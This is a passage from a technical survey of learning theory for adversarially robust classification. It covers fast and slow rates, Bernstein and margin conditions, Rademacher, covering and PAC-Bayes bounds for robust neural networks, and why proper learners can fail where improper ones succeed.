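For an infinite class, log N becomes v times a logarithm of n, so the realisable rate is v/n up to logarithmic factors. The argument doesn't depend on how the 0–1 loss values are produced, so it also applies to the robust loss.

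The assumption of a near-perfect model may not carry over to the robust setting. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives an example. Two classes are Gaussian clouds with unit variance in every direction, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 6. Without an attack, the best classifier errs about once in a billion. Now suppose an adversary can move every coordinate by up to 6/√d. If μ has d equal entries, the adversary can centre both clouds at the origin, and no classifier beats random guessing. If μ has a single nonzero entry and d = 784, the best robust error is still a few in a billion.

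On CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues' extrapolation puts the lowest robust risk near 0.1, the gain would be modest. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) shows how the rate changes from fast to slow. If R* is the lowest risk in the class, the sample size needed for excess risk τ is proportional to (1/τ) · (R* + τ)/τ. At R* = 0.1, the second factor is 3 for τ = 0.05 and 101 for τ = 0.001. A learner aiming for a risk within five percentage points of the best model's is therefore still close to the fast regime, and the sample size grows as 1/τ² only at much higher precision.

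### Localisation

The Chernoff argument needs a finite class or a finite VC dimension. In *Local Rademacher complexities*, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) developed a more general method that measures the complexity of only those models whose risk or variance is below some level r.

For N models with robust error at most r, the signed sum of losses has typical size √(rn) instead of √n, so the complexity is at most about √(2r log N/n). If the trained model has zero training loss, its robust risk is at most the deviation over whatever part of the class it is known to lie in. This bound on the risk can narrow that part of the class, so the argument can be repeated. The numbers below are for a million models and n = 10,000, and omit constant factors.

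- With r = 1, which covers the whole class, the deviation is 0.053. So the trained model has risk at most 0.053.
- With r = 0.053, the deviation is 0.012.
- With r = 0.012, it is 0.006.

The sequence converges to the level at which r equals its own deviation, r = √(2r log N/n), which gives r = 2 log N/n = 0.0028. This fixed point is of order 1/n, although the deviation bound used at every step is of order 1/√n for fixed r. Subtler local measures exist, but in his *Rejoinder* (2007) to comments on a lecture about the method, Koltchinskii thought the fixed-point version much more practical.

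The method works for any class of bounded losses, so it also applies to robust losses. The hard part is bounding the complexity of the small subclass. Srebro and colleagues point this out for ordinary losses, and the bound is at least as hard to obtain for the robust losses of a neural network.

### The Bernstein condition

Localisation can also work when no model is near perfect, provided that models with nearly optimal risk also behave like the best model f*. The Bernstein condition makes this precise. For some constant C and an exponent κ between 0 and 1, every f in F satisfies

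E[(g_f − g_f*)²] ≤ C (R(f) − R(f*))^κ

Let f have excess risk r. Training selects f over f* only if the sample estimate of the difference between their risks is off by at least r. That estimate has a standard deviation of at most √(C r^κ/n), so r is typically no larger than this. Solving for r gives a value of order (C/n)^(1/(2−κ)). The rate is 1/√n for κ = 0, n^(−2/3) for κ = 1/2 and 1/n for κ = 1. At n = 10,000 and C = 1, these are 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0001. Van Erven and colleagues state the same rates for classes that are not too large, such as those of finite VC dimension.

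This fast rate applies to the excess risk. The trained model's gap also includes R(f*) − R_n(f*), the sampling error for the best model. If f* has a robust error rate of 0.1 and n = 10,000, this term has a standard deviation of 0.003, regardless of κ. It averages to zero over samples, so the expected gap may still be small, but on any one sample the gap will usually be of order 1/√n.

For the ordinary 0–1 loss, the condition often follows from a margin assumption on the labels. Let p(x) be the probability of label +1 at x, and suppose |p(x) − 1/2| ≤ t with probability at most Ct^α. A classifier has excess risk |2p(x) − 1| at each input where it disagrees with the best one, so it cannot disagree often without increasing its overall risk. If the class contains the best possible classifier, κ = α/(1 + α).

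This argument fails for the robust loss, because the maximum over perturbations makes the loss at x depend on predictions throughout a neighborhood of x. For a one-dimensional example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let its label be its sign, without noise. Let q be the probability that x is positive, and let the inputs be uniform on each side of zero. Without an attack, any threshold between the largest negative and smallest positive training inputs has an error of order 1/n.

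Now let the adversary move x by up to ε ≤ 1/2. A threshold θ between −ε and ε loses exactly the inputs within ε of θ, so its robust risk is

R(θ) = ε + θ(2q − 1)

At q = 1/2 every such threshold has risk ε, but two thresholds θ and θ′ have different losses on a fraction |θ − θ′| of the inputs. The left side of the Bernstein condition is positive and the right side is zero, so the condition fails for every κ above 0.

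A slight imbalance between the classes then produces a slow rate. If positives are more common, the best threshold is −ε, which misclassifies some of the rarer negatives under attack. If negatives are more common, the best threshold is ε. The learner has to work out which class is rarer, as in the biased coin example. For q = 1/2 ± 1/(2√n), the sample suggests the wrong class 16% of the time, and choosing the wrong threshold adds 2ε/√n to the robust risk. The average excess robust risk is therefore about 0.32 ε/√n. This bound applies to every algorithm, since any other classifier fails under attack on at least the inputs where some threshold from −ε to ε fails. An attack can therefore turn a noiseless problem with rate 1/n into one whose excess robust risk shrinks only like 1/√n in the worst case, although the excess is small, about 0.0003 at ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000.

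The condition does sometimes hold under attack. If the robust loss changes by at most L times the distance the weights move, and the robust risk at w exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖w − w*‖², where w* is the minimizer, then κ = 1 with C = 2L²/λ. The curvature must be that of the robust risk, so a learner has to check it with the adversary present.

### Smooth losses with small risk

Most of the fast rates so far depend on the dimension or the number of models. Norm-based bounds for linear classifiers avoid this dependence, and Srebro and colleagues show that they can have fast rates too if the loss is smooth. A loss φ is H-smooth if its slope changes by at most H times the change in the prediction. A smooth loss that is never negative must be nearly flat wherever it is nearly zero, or it would soon drop below zero. Their lemma gives the bound |φ′(t)| ≤ √(4Hφ(t)).

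The slow bound multiplies the complexity of F by the largest slope of the loss. Near a model with small risk, the typical slope is only about √(4HR). Putting this into the slow bound gives R ≤ R* + 4√(HR) Rad_n(F), and solving for R gives an excess risk of at most

16H Rad_n(F)² + 4√(HR*) Rad_n(F)

If R* = 0, only the square of the complexity remains, so 1/√n becomes 1/n. This argument is heuristic. The proof uses local Rademacher complexity and adds a factor of log³ n to the squared term, along with a constant that the paper only bounds by 100,000. At n = 10,000, log³ n alone is about 780, so the theorem establishes the rate but doesn't give a usable numerical bound.

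Smoothness is essential here. Let x be one of 2n perpendicular unit vectors, chosen at random, with label +1/√(2n) or −1/√(2n) according to a hidden sign for each vector. A linear function of norm 1 predicts every label exactly, so R* = 0. But n examples reveal at most half the signs, and under the absolute loss |f(x) − y| each unseen vector costs at least 1/√(2n) on average. The risk is at least 1/(2√(2n)) for every algorithm. (Srebro and colleagues print 1/(2√n), but their labels need a weight vector of norm √2.)

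Even when a loss is smooth in the weights, its maximum over perturbations generally is not. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the robust loss φ(y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) jumps by 2ε|φ′| whenever a weight passes through zero, because the adversary then reverses its perturbation of that coordinate. In a network, the gradient can jump whenever a different perturbation becomes the worst one.

But the theorem requires the loss to be smooth only in the prediction. If the loss φ decreases as the margin grows, its largest value over the perturbation set is φ at the smallest margin, so the robust loss is a smooth function of the worst-case margin. The theorem therefore applies with F replaced by F̃, the class of worst-case margins. For linear classifiers with bounded Euclidean norm, the earlier result gives Rad_n(F̃) ≤ W(X + ε√d)/√n. If some classifier in the class has zero robust loss, the excess robust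 risk is then of order HW²(X + ε√d)²/n, up to logarithms. In the earlier example, W²(X + ε√d)² is 164, compared with 100 without an adversary.

The inequality between slope and value also holds for the robust loss as a function of the weights. The gradient of the robust loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation, so its norm is still at most √(4H_w) times the square root of the robust loss, where H_w is the smoothness constant in the weights. For convex losses, Srebro and colleagues' analysis of one-pass gradient descent relies only on this inequality. A single pass of adversarial training from w = 0, with an exact attack, step size 1/(4H_w) and averaged weights, has expected robust risk at most 4H_w‖w*‖²/n if w* has zero robust loss.

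With the squared hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin)², H_w is 2 × 12.8² = 328 in the example. For ‖w*‖ = 1, the fast bound on the robust error is 0.13 at n = 10,000 and 0.013 at n = 100,000. The slow bound adds about 29.7/√n to the training loss, which is 0.30 and 0.094 at the same sample sizes. The two bounds are not exactly comparable, because the fast one is for an average over samples and the slow one holds with 95% confidence.

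In this problem, analysing one algorithm gives the same rate as analysing the whole class, and removes only the logarithms and the huge constant. So uniform convergence gives only 1/√n if the phrase means a bound over the entire class for every distribution. The wider set of proofs that use Rademacher complexity and similar tools reaches 1/n when the analysis is localised and the problem is favourable.

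### Robust problems with known rates

For Gaussian data, we can compare these rates with the best that any algorithm can achieve. Schmidt and colleagues place the two class centres at θ and −θ, with θ of length √d, and add noise of standard deviation about d^(1/4) to each coordinate. A single example is enough to learn a linear classifier with 1% ordinary error. For 1% robust error at a constant ε up to 1/4, order ε²√d examples are enough, and every algorithm needs at least order ε²√d/log d.

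The classifier uses ŵ, the average of yᵢxᵢ, as its weight vector. The signal ⟨ŵ, θ⟩ is about d. Each coordinate of ŵ also contains noise of size d^(1/4)/√n. This noise dominates until n is large, so ‖ŵ‖₁ is about d · d^(1/4)/√n. The adversary reduces the margin by ε‖ŵ‖₁. This reduction is smaller than the signal only if √n exceeds εd^(1/4), which gives the requirement n > ε²√d.

The result fixes the target error and describes how n must grow with the dimension. It shows that some of the extra examples needed for robustness are unavoidable, but it doesn't determine how the excess risk shrinks with n. The number of extra examples also depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to ±1 undoes any attack with ε below 1 and needs no more examples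 than without an adversary.

Dan and colleagues do give a rate in n. For Gaussian classes with unit covariance under an ℓ∞ attack, the best robust classifier shrinks every coordinate of μ towards zero by ε and uses the result as its weight vector. Let s be the length of the shrunken vector. The lowest robust error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds s. Their method estimates μ and the covariance from the data and then computes the robust classifier for these estimates. Its excess robust risk is of order

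s · e^(−s²/2) · d/n

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than lower-order factors in s. The error in the estimated weights is of order √(d/n). The robust risk is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the weights raises it only by the square of that error.

This rate is possible even when no model is near-perfect. At s = 1.28, the lowest robust error is 10%, and the excess still shrinks like 1/n. With d = 50 and n = 10,000, d/n is 0.005, whereas √(d/n) is 0.07. The rate depends on a strong assumption about the data, which the method uses directly.

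The adversary changes the constant in the rate but not the exponent of n. An attack that shifts every example of a class by the same vector reduces the problem to ordinary Gaussian classification with closer class centres, so the ordinary lower bound applies. If ‖μ‖ = 3 and the attack reduces s from 3 to 1.28, the factor e^(−s²/2) rises about fortyfold. In extreme cases the increase is exponential in d.

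A good rate also requires the right algorithm. The estimator of Schmidt and colleagues converges to the best classifier for unattacked data, which is generally not the best one under attack. In a simulation by Dan and colleagues with d = 50 and ε = 0.1, its excess robust risk levelled off above zero as n rose to 12,800, while their own method's excess robust risk kept falling.

Without a Gaussian or similar model, rates depend on how smooth the unknown function is. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) studies neural networks that only approximate the target, so the network must grow with n. For Lipschitz losses, its bound on the excess robust risk shrinks like n^(−k/(2d+3k)) up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension and k is the target's smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. The exponent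 k/(2d+3k) is always below 1/3. At d = 784 and k = 2, going from one example to 10,000 reduces n^(−k/(2d+3k)) by only about 1%. This is an upper bound, so the true rate may be faster.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, have matching upper and lower bounds for Euclidean attacks. They assume that p(x) has smoothness k and that the margin condition holds with exponent α. If p(x) is equally smooth in all directions, the best achievable excess is of order

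n^(−k(1+α)/(2k+d)) + ψ(ε)

where ψ(ε) is proportional to ε when αk > 1 and to a fractional power of ε when αk < 1. The first term beats 1/√n when 2αk > d. With d = 2, k = 2 and α = 1 it is n^(−2/3), but with d = 20 it is n^(−1/6). Under their assumptions the exponent cannot exceed 2/3 in two or more dimensions.

The term ψ(ε) does not shrink with n, because Zhang, Peng and Yang measure the excess over the lowest ordinary risk, whereas the other rates in this section use the lowest robust risk. In the worst case, even a learner who knows the distribution has an excess of ψ(ε), since inputs within ε of the boundary can be attacked. Their theorem therefore does not determine how fast a learner approaches the best robust classifier. In the threshold example above, the excess over the lowest robust risk was about 0.32 ε/√n. A term of this kind is always smaller than ε, so it can't be identified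 from a result that holds only up to constant factors.

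## What does the worst case over a class cost for neural networks?

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation, and the adversary adds only a modest term to the complexity. Neural networks have no such formula, and although uniform bounds for robust networks still shrink like 1/√n, their constants are so large that the bounds give no useful information about the error of a realistic network.

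### Why the layer-by-layer argument fails

A network with J layers computes

f(x) = W_J ρ(W_{J−1} ⋯ ρ(W₁x))

where each W_j is a matrix of weights and ρ is an activation function, which acts on every number separately. The usual choice is the ReLU, ρ(t) = max(0, t). Let M_j be an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of W_j, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Without an attack, the standard argument peels off one layer at a time. Removing the last layer costs at most a factor of 2M_J:

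Rad_S(J layers) ≤ 2M_J · Rad_S(J − 1 layers)

After J − 1 such steps, the remaining class is linear and has complexity at most M₁X/√n. For two layers with M₁ = M₂ = 1, X = 10 and n = 10,000, the ordinary complexity is therefore at most 0.20. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) later reduced the growth with depth from 2^J to √J.

Peeling relies on both sides of the inequality using the same inputs. Under attack, each training input is replaced by its worst perturbation, which depends on every layer, including the one just removed. Suppose there is a single input x = 0 with label +1, an adversary who can move it by ε, and two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If the output weights are 1 and −1, the output is x and the adversary chooses −ε. If they are −1 and 1, the output is −x and the adversary chooses ε. The two networks therefore have different worst inputs even though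 they share the same hidden layer. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the usual covering argument, which approximates each layer's outputs for fixed inputs from the layer below, fails for the same reason.

### Surrogate losses

One way around the problem is to replace the robust loss with a larger loss that contains no maximum over inputs. Khim and Loh (2018) do this with a tree transform, which unfolds the network into a tree and lets the adversary perturb each path from input to output separately. This freedom can only help the adversary, so the new loss is never below the robust loss, but it can be much higher. If both output weights in the example above are −1, the output is −|x|. One perturbation shared by both units can lower it by ε, whereas separate perturbations can lower it by 2ε.

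Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each of the m hidden units is either on or off, and which of the 2^m on–off patterns occurs at an input determines the network's slope there. The steepest slope over all patterns limits how much an attack can change the output. It is hard to find because it requires maximising a quadratic expression in variables that can only be +1 or −1. The relaxation replaces the products of these variables with the entries of any positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal entries are at most 1. A computer can solve the relaxed problem in polynomial time, and its maximum is at least as large as the original maximum.

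The resulting reduction in the margin depends on the weights but not on the input, as for linear classifiers. The attack therefore adds only one term to the generalisation bound, 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n). Here γ is the required margin, b₁ limits the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer, and b₂ limits the sum of the Euclidean norms of the output weight vectors. With ε = 0.1, n = 10,000 and the other quantities equal to 1, this term is 0.002 for any input dimension.

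Both methods give an upper bound on the robust risk, but the bound starts from the surrogate loss on the training set instead of the robust loss. If the surrogate loss is much larger than the robust loss, the guarantee is weak and gives little information about the robust generalisation gap. This matters less to someone who trains on the surrogate.

Gao and Wang (2021) instead use the loss under a one-step gradient attack. That loss can be lower than the robust loss, so a model with a low value on new data may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. According to Xiao and colleagues (2026), Gao and Wang's bound also requires the gradient of the loss to have norm at least κ everywhere, and it grows without limit as κ approaches zero.

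### Direct bounds for two layers

Awasthi and colleagues bound the complexity of the robust loss itself for networks with one hidden layer of m units. Suppose each hidden unit's weight vector has Euclidean norm at most W, the absolute output weights sum to at most Λ, and no pixel value exceeds 1. For a ReLU network under an ℓ∞ attack, the bound is

(WΛ√d (1 + ε)/√n) · (1 + √(d(m + 1) log 36))

The last factor is roughly twice the square root of the number of weights. With d = 784 and m = 100, it is about 534. For W = Λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the whole bound is about 164, and even a complexity of 1/2 is too large to be informative about an error rate.

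They also give a bound without this factor, for ReLU networks and attacks measured in an ℓᵣ norm with r strictly between 1 and ∞. It uses the fact that the pattern of positive, zero and negative hidden units determines the worst perturbation. The new factor is C√Π, where Π is the largest number of groups into which a network can sort the training inputs by pattern, and C is the number of possible groupings. Neither contains d explicitly, but both can grow with n, and if they do, the bound shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Under further assumptions, Π is at most m raised to an exponent of order 1/ε², so the exponent is of order 100 at ε = 0.1.

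### A covering argument for any depth

Xiao and colleagues published the first bound on the robust complexity of deeper networks in 2022. The argument, which their 2026 paper gives in full, covers the space of weights instead of the outputs of each layer. The steps below are for ReLU networks and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1.

1. **Compare two networks at one input.** Suppose f has a larger robust loss than g on some example, and f reaches this loss at the perturbed input x_f. The ordinary loss of g at x_f is at most g's robust loss. So the difference between the two robust losses is at most the difference between the two ordinary losses at x_f. The paper calls x_f an intermediate adversarial example. This step needs no formula for x_f.
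2. **Change one layer at a time.** Let X̃ be the largest Euclidean norm of any perturbed input, which is at most X + ε√d for an ℓ∞ attack. The signal entering layer j has norm at most X̃M₁⋯M_{j−1}. Replacing W_j with a matrix at Frobenius distance δ_j changes that layer's output by at most δ_j times this norm, and later layers multiply the change by at most M_{j+1}⋯M_J. With A = X̃M₁⋯M_J, the final output changes by at most Aδ_j/M_j. This holds for every perturbed input, and so for x_f.
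3. **Count the networks in the cover.** Setting δ_j = uM_j/(JA) limits the total change to u. A layer with p_j weights needs at most (3M_j/δ_j)^(p_j) matrices to cover it. If the network has P weights in total, then log N(u) ≤ P log(3JA/u).
4. **Apply Dudley's bound.** Since log N(u) grows only logarithmically as u shrinks, the integral is finite, and

Rad_S(G) ≤ 24A √(P log 3J)/√n

A two-layer network with d = 784, m = 100 and both norm limits equal to 1 has P = 78,500 weights. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 gives X̃ = 12.8, so at n = 10,000 the bound is about 1,150, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary complexity. The perturbations account for only a factor of 1.28 in this gap, and nearly all the rest comes from the bound's dependence on the number of weights. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take more than a trillion examples.

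The two-layer bound of Awasthi and colleagues is lower than the paper's bound in this example, 164 instead of 1,150. It also covers a class at least as large, because rescaling the hidden units puts every ReLU network with these Frobenius limits into that class. The paper describes its own result as strictly tighter and attributes an extra √log n to the two-layer bound, but the theorem quoted above has no such factor.

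The same paper proves that, for some activation function and dataset, the robust complexity under a Euclidean attack is at least of order (X + ε)M₁⋯M_J/√n. No proof can therefore remove the product of norms for this class in general. The upper bound is larger by a factor of order m√(J log J), and it isn't known how much of that factor is necessary.

### Removing the width and dimension factors

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) cover the set of perturbations instead of the weights. They place a fine grid over the perturbation set, add every grid point to every training input, and apply an ordinary covering bound to the enlarged dataset. Ordinary bounds grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but the number of grid points is exponential in the dimension d, so a factor of √d remains. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) puts the total excess over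 the standard bound at √(Jd) or more.

That standard bound, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), avoids such factors by approximating the product of W with a fixed matrix of inputs Z. Suppose the absolute entries of W sum to at most a. Then W is an average of matrices that each have a single nonzero entry of size a. Draw K of these matrices at random and average them. If Z has Frobenius norm b, at least one possible draw gives a product within ab/√K of WZ. For a matrix with m rows and d columns there are at most (2dm)^K draws, so an accuracy of u requires a cover whose logarithm is about

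(a²b²/u²) log(2dm)

The dimensions enter only through a logarithm. This method is called Maurey sparsification.

Xiao and colleagues (2024) adapt it with what they call a uniform cover, a set of matrices that contains a good approximation to W for every possible Z. The set of all K-fold averages has this property, because the same matrices are available whatever Z is. Let s_j limit the spectral norm of W_j, the most by which it can stretch a vector, and let a_j limit the sum of its absolute entries. Up to constants and logarithms, their bound on the robust gap for a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 is

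(X̃ s₁⋯s_J/√n) · (Σ (a_j/s_j)^(2/3))^(3/2) + √(log(1/δ)/n)

Replacing X̃ with X gives the first version of the 2017 bound. If the result is right, the adversary raises the bound only by increasing the size of the inputs.

However, one step of the proof appears incomplete. In a uniform cover, the matrix that approximates W may be different for each Z. In the proof, Z consists of intermediate adversarial examples, which depend on the approximating network as well as the original one, so the choice of matrix seems to depend on inputs that themselves depend on that choice. A cover in which one matrix works for all perturbed inputs would avoid the problem. The weight-space cover has this property, but it adds a factor of √P to the bound. The match with the standard bound is therefore better treated as a claim than as a settled theorem.

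The adversarial bound also matches only a weaker form of the standard bound. A later version replaces a_j with a norm that can be up to √d times smaller, but its cover depends on the data, and the 2024 paper does not extend that version to attacks.

### Why the √d lower bound does not contradict this

Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound that seems to rule out such a match. They consider all ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r. Under an ℓ∞ attack, if every training input has Euclidean norm X, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least a constant times

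r(X + ε√d)/√n

The 2024 bound contains the same √d, because X̃ can be as large as X + ε√d. The bound grows logarithmically with dimension only if X̃ is held fixed.

The two papers also consider different classes. Yin and colleagues limit only the spectral norms, so their class includes networks whose first-layer units give all d inputs weights of equal magnitude. The absolute weights of each such unit sum to √d times their Euclidean norm. The 2024 bound also limits this sum, so it either excludes these networks or has to be larger to include them.

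The effect of the √d depends on the data. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can move a picture up to 1.74 in Euclidean distance. A uniformly mid-grey picture has norm 27.7, so the attack raises this norm by at most about 6%.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes analysis takes a different route and also arrives at 1/√n. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before training. After training, it adds random noise to the learned weights w and asks how much noise the network tolerates. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate the basic lemma, due to Neyshabur and colleagues. If the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 with probability at least 1/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

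error(w) ≤ training margin error(w) + 4√((KL + log(6n/δ))/(n − 1))

The margin error counts every training example whose margin is γ or less. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from the prior. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same standard deviation, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), so a network that tolerates more noise has a smaller bound.

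Under attack, the noise must leave the output nearly unchanged at every perturbed input. For a Euclidean attack these inputs have norm at most X + ε. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) show that replacing X with X + ε is the only change the bound needs. Up to constants, the robust error exceeds the robust margin error on the training set by at most

√([(X + ε)² J² m log(Jm) · Φ + log(Jn/δ)] / (γ²n))

with

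Φ = (Π ‖W_j‖²) · Σ (‖W_j‖_F²/‖W_j‖²)

where ‖W_j‖ is the spectral norm and ‖W_j‖_F the Frobenius norm. An earlier bound by Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) for a one-step attack contained a further factor that grew with ε/κ, where κ is again a lower limit on the gradient norm.

This bound depends on the learned weights through Φ and the margins, so it can differ between two checkpoints of the same run, unlike a bound over one fixed class. A Rademacher bound can vary in the same way if we prove it for a grid of norm limits and then apply it with the tightest limits that fit the trained network. But both kinds of bound hold for all weights at once, so two training procedures that reach the same weights get the same bound, regardless of the number of steps or the step size.

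The bounds use different norms, so their explicit width factors alone don't show which is smallest. The table compares them for an idealised network with five layers, 512 inputs and 512 units per layer. Each weight matrix is orthogonal with entries of ±1/√512, so it has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 22.6, and the absolute values of its entries sum to about 11,600. The last column gives the multiple of X̃/√n in each bound for a margin of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

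| Bound | Norms used | Explicit size factor | Multiple of X̃/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-space cover, Xiao and colleagues (2026) | Frobenius | m√J | 7 billion |
| Perturbation grid, Mustafa and colleagues | Spectral and group norms | √(Jd) | 290,000 |
| Uniform cover, Xiao and colleagues (2024) | Spectral and entry sum | None | 130,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, Xiao, Sun and Luo | Spectral and Frobenius | J√m | 5,700 |

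The uniform cover has no explicit width factor, but it still gives a larger value than PAC-Bayes because the entry sum of a dense matrix grows with its width. The uniform cover would compare better with PAC-Bayes if the matrices were sparse.

Jin and colleagues turn the PAC-Bayes approach into a training method. They drop the usual assumption that the random weights are independent and derive a robust bound that includes their correlations. They therefore penalise these correlations during adversarial training, using the covariance of each layer's activations. They report better robustness on several datasets and architectures, both with the penalty alone and combined with other methods. But a penalty can work for reasons unrelated to the bound that motivated it, so these gains are weak evidence that the bound explains the gap.

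### Measured values

Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained 88 VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the norms that appear in their bound. The adversarially trained networks had consistently larger products of layer norms, relative to their margins, than the networks with standard training.

On CIFAR-10, a VGG-19 network with standard training had a gap of 10.5 points on unperturbed images. With adversarial training, the gap was 26.3 points on unperturbed images and 58.9 points under attack. The paper attributes the increase from 10.5 to 26.3 to larger weight norms, which is plausible, though the evidence is a correlation. It attributes the further increase under attack partly to the larger constant in the robust bound. This explanation is weaker, because most of the increase in the constant comes from a width factor that the proof introduces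 through the weight-space cover. The attack itself enlarges a typical input by only a few per cent, which can't explain why the gap more than doubles.

In the experiments, increasing weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, lowered the norms and narrowed the robust gap, but it raised the training error. At a weight decay of 0.009, the network learned nothing, with 90% error on both training and test data. The smallest weight norm reported for these adversarial runs was 6.01 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 0.004, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training.

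None of the bounds reported in these experiments is below 1. The paper reports bounds above 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. If the norms and margins stayed the same, reducing a bound from 10⁹ to 1 at the 1/√n rate would take 10¹⁸ times as many training images. A bound that started at the same value and shrank like 1/n would still need 10⁹ times as many.

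## Can a robust learner succeed where uniform convergence fails?

Better proofs might tighten the network bounds above. But for some classes, the uniform deviation of the robust loss stays large at every sample size, so no proof can give a useful uniform convergence bound. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct such classes in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* and show that a learner can still succeed on them if it is allowed to return a predictor from outside the class.

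### Two VC dimensions

As before, v₀ is the VC dimension of F, and v is the VC dimension of its robust loss class. This means v is the largest number of examples on which the models in F produce every pattern of robust successes and failures. Without an attack, v and v₀ are equal.

Under attack, either v₀ or v can be the larger. Suppose F contains every possible classifier on an infinite set of inputs, and the adversary may replace any input by any other. Then v₀ is infinite. Only the two constant classifiers can be robust, so there are just three robust loss functions: one for "always +1", one for "always −1" and one shared by all other classifiers. Hence v = 1, and uniform convergence holds. The harmful case is the opposite one, where v₀ is small and v is large.

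### One model per bit string

Take k inputs, all with label +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each string of k bits, build one model that outputs −1 at one "bad" input inside the perturbation set matching each 1 in the string, and +1 everywhere else. Choose the bad inputs so that no two models share one and none is among the original k inputs.

For k = 2, let the inputs be 0 and 10, and let the adversary move each by up to 1. Four models are enough.

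| Bit string | Inputs where the model answers −1 | Robust loss at 0 | Robust loss at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 10.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.2 and 10.2 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns contain all four patterns, so v is at least 2. The ordinary VC dimension is only 1. The models can give the input 0.1 either label, but they cannot label any pair of inputs in all four ways:

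- No model answers −1 at both 0.1 and 10.1, because these bad inputs belong to different models.
- The inputs 0.2 and 10.2 belong to the same model, so they always receive the same label.
- Every model answers +1 at an input that is not on the list.

The same three cases cover any k, so v₀ stays at 1 while v is at least k. All the models classify the original inputs correctly and differ only under attack. The bad inputs can also form short intervals instead of isolated points, as long as no two models share an interval.

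The construction needs large perturbation sets. Half of the 2^k strings have a 1 in any given place, so each perturbation set must contain 2^(k−1) different bad inputs. If the adversary has M options per input, k can be at most about log₂ M, which is consistent with the earlier upper limit on v of order v₀ log M. M is finite for digital images, but it can be very large. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options, so log₂ M is about 12,600. The upper limit therefore allows v to be thousands of times larger than v₀.

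### Why every proper rule fails

A proper learning rule always returns a member of F. Minimising the empirical robust risk over F is proper, and so is adversarial training of a network with a fixed architecture. A variation on the construction rules out robust learning by any proper rule, which a large v alone does not.

Suppose there are 3n inputs, and we keep only the models whose bit string contains exactly n ones. Each remaining model fails under attack on n of the inputs and is robust on the other 2n. Let the distribution be uniform over 2n of the inputs, where the learner does not know which. One model in F fails only on the n inputs that never occur, so its robust risk is zero.

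The learner sees n examples, so it sees at most n different inputs. It must return a model with n failures, and its best option is to place them all on inputs it has not seen. If the 2n inputs in the distribution were chosen at random, each unseen input is among them with probability at least 1/2. On average, at least n/2 of the failures then fall on inputs in the distribution, which gives an expected robust risk of at least (n/2)/(2n) = 1/4. So for some choice of the 2n inputs, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

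For a fixed class of this kind, a larger sample would solve the problem, because the learner would eventually see all 2n inputs. Montasser and colleagues rule this out by combining such classes, one for every sample size, into a single class. They place the classes on separate inputs and make each class's models wrong on the inputs of all the others. The union still has VC dimension at most 1, and no sample size is large enough for a proper rule.

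### How an improper learner succeeds

A majority vote of any three models in F is right at every perturbation of all 3n inputs, because no two models are wrong at the same input. The vote therefore has zero robust risk. It is not in F, since every model in F fails on n inputs, so a learning rule that may return it is improper.

The general result is that every class with finite v₀ is robustly learnable by an improper rule, whatever the perturbation sets. The proof uses sample compression. Suppose a rule can rebuild its predictor from only s of the n training examples. The other n − s examples then serve as fresh data for that predictor. There are at most n^s ordered choices of s examples, so the earlier realisable bound for a finite class applies, with n^s predictors and n − s examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor that such a rule can rebuild and that has zero empirical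 robust risk satisfies

R ≤ (s ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − s)

At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0095 for s = 10 and 0.093 for s = 100, but it exceeds 1 for s = 1,000. Neither v nor the size of the perturbation sets appears in the bound.

What remains is to find a robust predictor that a few examples determine. Montasser and colleagues first treat the realisable case, in which some model in F has zero robust risk:

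1. Go through all subsets of n₀ training examples, with n₀ of order v₀. For each one, pick a model in F that is robustly right on the whole subset. These models form a pool.
2. Add every perturbation of every training input to the data, with the original's label. Where all models in the pool treat several perturbed inputs alike, keep only one of them. This leaves a finite set.
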